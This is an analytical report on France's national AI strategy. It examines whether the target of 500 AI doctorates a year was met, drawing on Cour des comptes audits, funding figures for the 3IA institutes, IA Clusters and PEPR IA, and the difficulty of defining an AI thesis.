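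When the government launched the second phase of the strategy in November 2021, the Ministère de l'Économie credited the first phase with nearly 370 extra thesis contracts, about a hundred of them CIFRE theses, and with 500 new AI doctors in total (*Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, 2021). Without the CIFRE theses, about 270 contracts remain, close to ANR's own figure of 274.

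The 500 people cannot have been doctors yet, because the first ANR contracts had started only a year earlier. The ministry must have been counting students it expected to finish. About 130 of them did not have one of the 370 contracts. The ministry did not say where they came from, but the 3IA institutes are the most likely source.

The government's tally of 500 doctorates is a total for the whole first phase, while the target was 500 a year. ANR's contracts covered three intakes, from 2020 to 2022. The promised increase of 250 doctorates a year would have added 750 over three years, so the tally is two thirds of that increase.

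A later estimate for the 3IA institutes could close the gap, but it counts postdocs together with doctoral students. According to the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Inria estimated that the institutes had financed nearly 500 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in four years. Adding the 370 contracts gives about 870 people. Using Inria's earlier figure of about 200 new doctoral students at the institutes gives only about 570, but that figure dates from January 2021, when the institutes had barely started. The true number of doctoral students is probably somewhere in between.

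Both sums also treat every contract as an extra AI doctorate, which the overlapping applications at Paris-Saclay and elsewhere make doubtful.

France could also have reached 500 a year with money from other sources. Sixteen industrial groups, including Airbus, EDF, Renault and Thales, joined together to support about ten research chairs and finance more than a hundred AI theses, according to the Cour des comptes. Some of these theses may be CIFRE theses that the government had already counted.

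| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 a year | AI doctorates, probably finished theses | Baseline in 2018 | French Ministry of Higher Education and Research |
| Nearly 370 | Extra thesis contracts, including about 100 CIFRE theses | First phase, as of November 2021 | Ministère de l'Économie |
| 500 | "New doctors", most of them still students | First phase, as of November 2021 | Ministère de l'Économie |
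| Nearly 500 | Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers at the 3IA institutes | Four years | Cour des comptes |
| 150 | Doctoral students recruited by PEPR IA | From its start to the 2025 audit | Cour des comptes |
| 2,200 | People at doctoral level in the nine IA Clusters | 2023 | Cour des comptes |

### What counts as an AI thesis

A fair test would compare the number of AI theses started each year before and after 2020, using the same definition of an AI thesis throughout. If we counted defences instead, any change would appear at least three years later. The theses.fr catalogue could be used to find the titles, but someone would still have to decide which theses are about AI.

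A keyword search is the easiest method, but it probably exaggerates the growth. It would leave out a cosmologist who studied galaxy clusters with ordinary statistics in 2016 but include one who did the same work with a neural network in 2021, so the count would rise even if France had trained no additional AI specialists. Paris-Saclay's keyword count, for example, is too broad to compare with the ministry's national figure.

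Counting by source of funding has the opposite weakness. It includes all the students on ANR's AI contracts, even the one who worked on a database query language, and misses anyone who studied machine learning on an ordinary university contract.

The meaning of "AI" also changes over time. The Cour des comptes describes an "AI effect", in which people stop thinking of a technique as AI once it becomes routine. Its example is the pocket calculator. A count based on what researchers called AI in 2018 could therefore leave out work they would now include, or include work they would now leave out.

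### The indicators the government stopped following

The Cour des comptes first audited the strategy in April 2023. According to SCAI's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023), the audit covered research and higher education, the best-funded parts of the strategy. The court found that officials had gradually stopped monitoring and compiling the strategy's indicators and had not developed other measures of performance.

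Staff changes may have contributed. The first national coordinator's term ended in November 2019, two months after the doctoral call closed, and the post moved to the economy ministry in March 2020. The coordinator had little help beyond one deputy.

The auditors asked for a shared set of objectives and indicators, which the government adopted only in 2024. There are four, covering training, research rankings, start-up funding and the use of AI by companies. The training indicator is the total number of people who earn a degree or certificate in AI through the strategy's schemes, with a target of 50,000 for 2025 and 400,000 for 2030. A PhD counts the same as a certificate in that total, so even a complete failure to meet the original doctoral target might not visibly change it.

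The Cour des comptes reports that the coordinator relied more on senior experts than on indicators, which might have gone out of date quickly. That is a reasonable defence where the technology keeps changing, but a weaker one for doctorates, because a yearly count of new students would have been as useful in 2023 as in 2018.

By 2025 the government had carried out four of the seven recommendations from the first audit and parts of two others. The research ministry had not acted on the remaining one, which was to forecast how many teachers, lecturers and researchers trained in using AI the country would need. Without that forecast, it is hard to say whether 500 doctorates a year was the right number.

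### The doctoral money in proportion

The state planned to spend €1,527 million on the first phase and committed about €1,272 million. It budgeted €445 million for AI research but committed about €588 million, nearly half of the total. The research money covered the 3IA institutes, research chairs, computing, joint research with companies and doctorates. ANR's 274 contracts accounted for roughly €16 million, less than 3% of the research money.

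The auditors warn that these amounts are approximate. Officials had great difficulty reconstructing the budget, partly because the money came from many existing programmes. For higher education below doctoral level, for example, the original budget was €128 million and the government's November 2021 table showed €46 million of public money, but the Cour des comptes found that the state had committed nothing.

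The 3IA institutes ran some courses, but the state paid for more doctoral contracts while dropping the budget that could have been used to train more master's graduates to take them up.

In 2021 the government announced €1.5 billion of state money for the second phase, but it later cut the programme to €1,055 million. About two thirds of that, €688 million, is for research and higher education. The two phases total roughly €2.3 billion. This is close to the €2.4 billion cost that the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, gives for the strategy in a report from its 2025–2026 session.

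### The IA Clusters

The largest part of the second phase is the IA Clusters, nine university centres for AI research and teaching. ANR manages the funding and Inria steers the programme. An international jury assessed the applications, and the state chose four former 3IA institutes and five other centres.

In 2020, ANR paid a fixed amount towards each of a known number of doctoral contracts. A cluster instead receives one large grant for research and teaching, and doctoral students are only part of what it supports. The audit does not give the number of doctoral contracts funded by the €360 million.

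| Cluster | Lead institutions | Earlier support | State grant (€ million) | Private co-financing |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| PR[AI]RIE-PSAI | Paris Sciences et Lettres | 3IA institute | 75 | 33% |
| MIAI | Grenoble Alpes | 3IA institute | 70 | 36% |
| Hi! PARIS | Institut Polytechnique de Paris, HEC Paris | About 25 doctoral contracts | 70 | 43% |
| PostGenAI@PARIS | Sorbonne | 21 doctoral contracts | 35 | 42% |
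| ENACT | Lorraine, Strasbourg | About 27 doctoral contracts | 30 | 48% |
| DATAIA | Paris-Saclay | 30 doctoral contracts | 20 | 220% |
| ANITI | Toulouse | 3IA institute | 20 | 20% |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur | Côte d'Azur | 3IA institute | 20 | 222% |
| SequoIA | Rennes | About 17 doctoral contracts | 20 | 45% |

The grants and co-financing rates come from the Cour des comptes. The rates appear to be percentages of the state grant, since two are above 100%. If so, companies promised about €210 million. In the 2020 programme, much of the co-financing came from regions and other public bodies. The minimum rate for the clusters was 20%, and only Toulouse is at that level.

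All five clusters that were not 3IA institutes are at places that won doctoral contracts in 2020. This does not prove that the contracts helped them win, since strong AI departments would be likely to succeed in both competitions. The newer funding is also more concentrated, as Lille, Aix-Marseille, Lyon, Normandy and Nantes together won about 71 of the 2020 contracts but none leads a cluster.

The government announced the clusters in November 2021 but committed the first money only in November 2024, two years after the universities had applied. All nine grants exceeded €15 million, so they needed approval first from the executive committee of the France 2030 national investment plan and then from the prime minister, which took several months. By 30 June 2025, ANR had paid out €61 million.

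The 3IA institutes received temporary funding between the two schemes. Other universities had to start the last of their 2020 contracts by December 2022, so neither scheme covered their autumn 2023 and autumn 2024 intakes. Some, like Sorbonne, could recruit through other doctoral programmes.

While they waited, the government also cut the clusters' budget from €450 million to €360 million and their duration from seven years to five. With the shorter duration, a university can recruit doctoral students in only the first three years, instead of the first five, if it wants its grant to pay for their whole three-year contracts.

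### PEPR IA and ordinary research grants

PEPR IA is a national research programme that Inria, CNRS and CEA lead with money from ANR. Its nine projects involve more than 50 teams and cover topics such as trustworthy AI, AI that uses little energy and the mathematics behind AI. Students join one of these projects, so the programme's leaders have more influence over thesis subjects than ANR had in 2020, when each university chose its own subjects.

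By the 2025 audit, PEPR IA had recruited 150 doctoral students. Conferences had accepted nearly 90 of its papers, two thirds of them at leading venues. If it pays the full cost of each contract, estimated at €107,000 in late 2022, the students account for about €16 million of its €73 million budget. ANR spent about the same amount on its share of the 274 contracts in the earlier programme.

The themes date from late 2021. Despite a wide consultation of scientists, generative AI was not among the priorities, and the first money came only in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. Choosing subjects centrally and then taking two years to begin risks missing such developments, although a thesis can change direction more easily than a national programme.

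ANR also supports AI through its general calls, in which researchers propose their own subjects. Since 2018 it has given €340 million to 720 AI projects outside the national strategy, according to the Cour des comptes. Such grants often pay for a doctoral student, so they may well have supported more AI theses than the 2020 programme, although the audit does not include the number of students.

### From 200 extra theses to 3,600 students

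In its November 2021 plan, the Ministère de l'Économie aimed to fund at least 200 extra theses a year by 2025, once the schemes were fully running. It did not say what the 200 would be added to. France would be aiming for 700 AI doctorates a year if they were added to the earlier target, but the total could be lower or higher if they were added to the number it was already producing.

The new schemes were probably not adding 200 theses a year by mid-2025. PEPR IA's 150 students were spread over two intakes, or about 75 a year. The clusters would have had to provide most of the rest, and they had only just begun to receive their money.

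The clusters have a separate target for 2030. Their doctoral numbers are to grow by 64%, from 2,200 people in 2023 to 3,600. The planned increases are much larger at master's level, from 21,000 to 45,000, and at bachelor's level, from 9,000 to 34,000.

The Cour des comptes describes these figures as graduates per year in its text, but as people trained in its table. For doctorates, the table's description is much more plausible. Paris-Saclay's 1,157 defences in 2023 were about 8% of the French total, which implies around 14,500 doctorates nationally. If the clusters produced 2,200 doctors a year, their AI doctorates alone would make up about 15% of French doctorates in all fields. The 2,200 figure is probably the number of students enrolled.

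In that case, if a thesis lasts three to three and a half years, the clusters were taking on roughly 630 to 730 new doctoral students a year in 2023. That is well above 500 and would mean that France had more than doubled its AI doctorates. But the clusters seem to define AI much more broadly than the ministry did in 2018. They counted 21,000 people at master's level in 2023, whereas the ministry had found only 672 final-year students in specialised AI master's degrees in 2016, a difference that reflects the change of definition as much as growth in training.

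The 2030 target would also be expensive to meet with new contracts. An extra 1,400 students would cost about €50 million a year at late-2022 prices, and the cluster grants average €72 million a year for all purposes. Universities will need to fund many of these students from their own budgets and with money from companies and regions. They could also get closer to the target by counting more existing theses as AI.

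ANR planned to measure the clusters' first results in 2026. Those results can settle the question only if ANR reports enrolled students and graduates separately and keeps the definition used for 2023.

The government launched a third phase in February 2025. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, cites France's third place in the 2023 Global AI Vibrancy Ranking, but a ranking does not show how many researchers a country trains. The measures that the Cour des comptes lists for this phase include a goal of training 15 million professionals by 2030 and €40 million for research and teaching chairs, but no target for doctorates. The auditors also found that the sums announced were far below those of the first two phases, and warned against treating the work on research and higher education as finished.

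### The case against project funding

The auditors mainly object that France funds AI research through a series of temporary competitions, each with its own deadline and priorities, and that universities pursue whatever money is available. In 2023 the court had already criticised the 3IA institutes' four-year funding as too short compared with that of similar German centres. The clusters' five-year funding is only slightly better.

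This criticism applies to ANR's doctoral call, which apparently had only one round. But a doctorate is temporary, so a fixed grant suits it better than it would suit a new department. The call also reached many universities that have no cluster today.

The problem is more serious for supervisors. The Cour des comptes found that cluster money mostly pays for temporary staff and hourly teaching, with no guarantee that the jobs will last. More doctoral students need more permanent researchers to supervise them, and a five-year grant cannot pay for a permanent post. Private employers also offer AI specialists salaries that universities struggle to match, much as Villani warned in 2018.

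The 3IA institutes rely on company contributions that vary, which adds to the uncertainty because each student must be paid for three years. According to the Assemblée nationale text on the Nice institute, this is a strong constraint, though the institute had so far managed to work with it.

The state wanted a rigorous assessment of the clusters, and part of the delay came from several rounds of revisions between universities and officials. It has also made funding for some chairs conditional on the university having qualified permanent staff. The €40 million scheme in the third phase requires new permanent posts, but the government had postponed it from the second phase and had not committed any money to it by June 2025.

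The auditors want the state to move away from calls for projects and write AI research and training into its multi-year contracts with universities. ANR would gradually return to its general calls, in which researchers choose the subject. That would give universities a steadier budget for doctoral students, but it could make the students harder to count. A university with a general budget has less reason to record which doctoral contracts are for AI, and the state has already lost track of one doctoral target. The multi-year contracts would need to specify a number of AI doctorates and define what counts as one, but the auditors' recommendation includes neither the number nor the definition.
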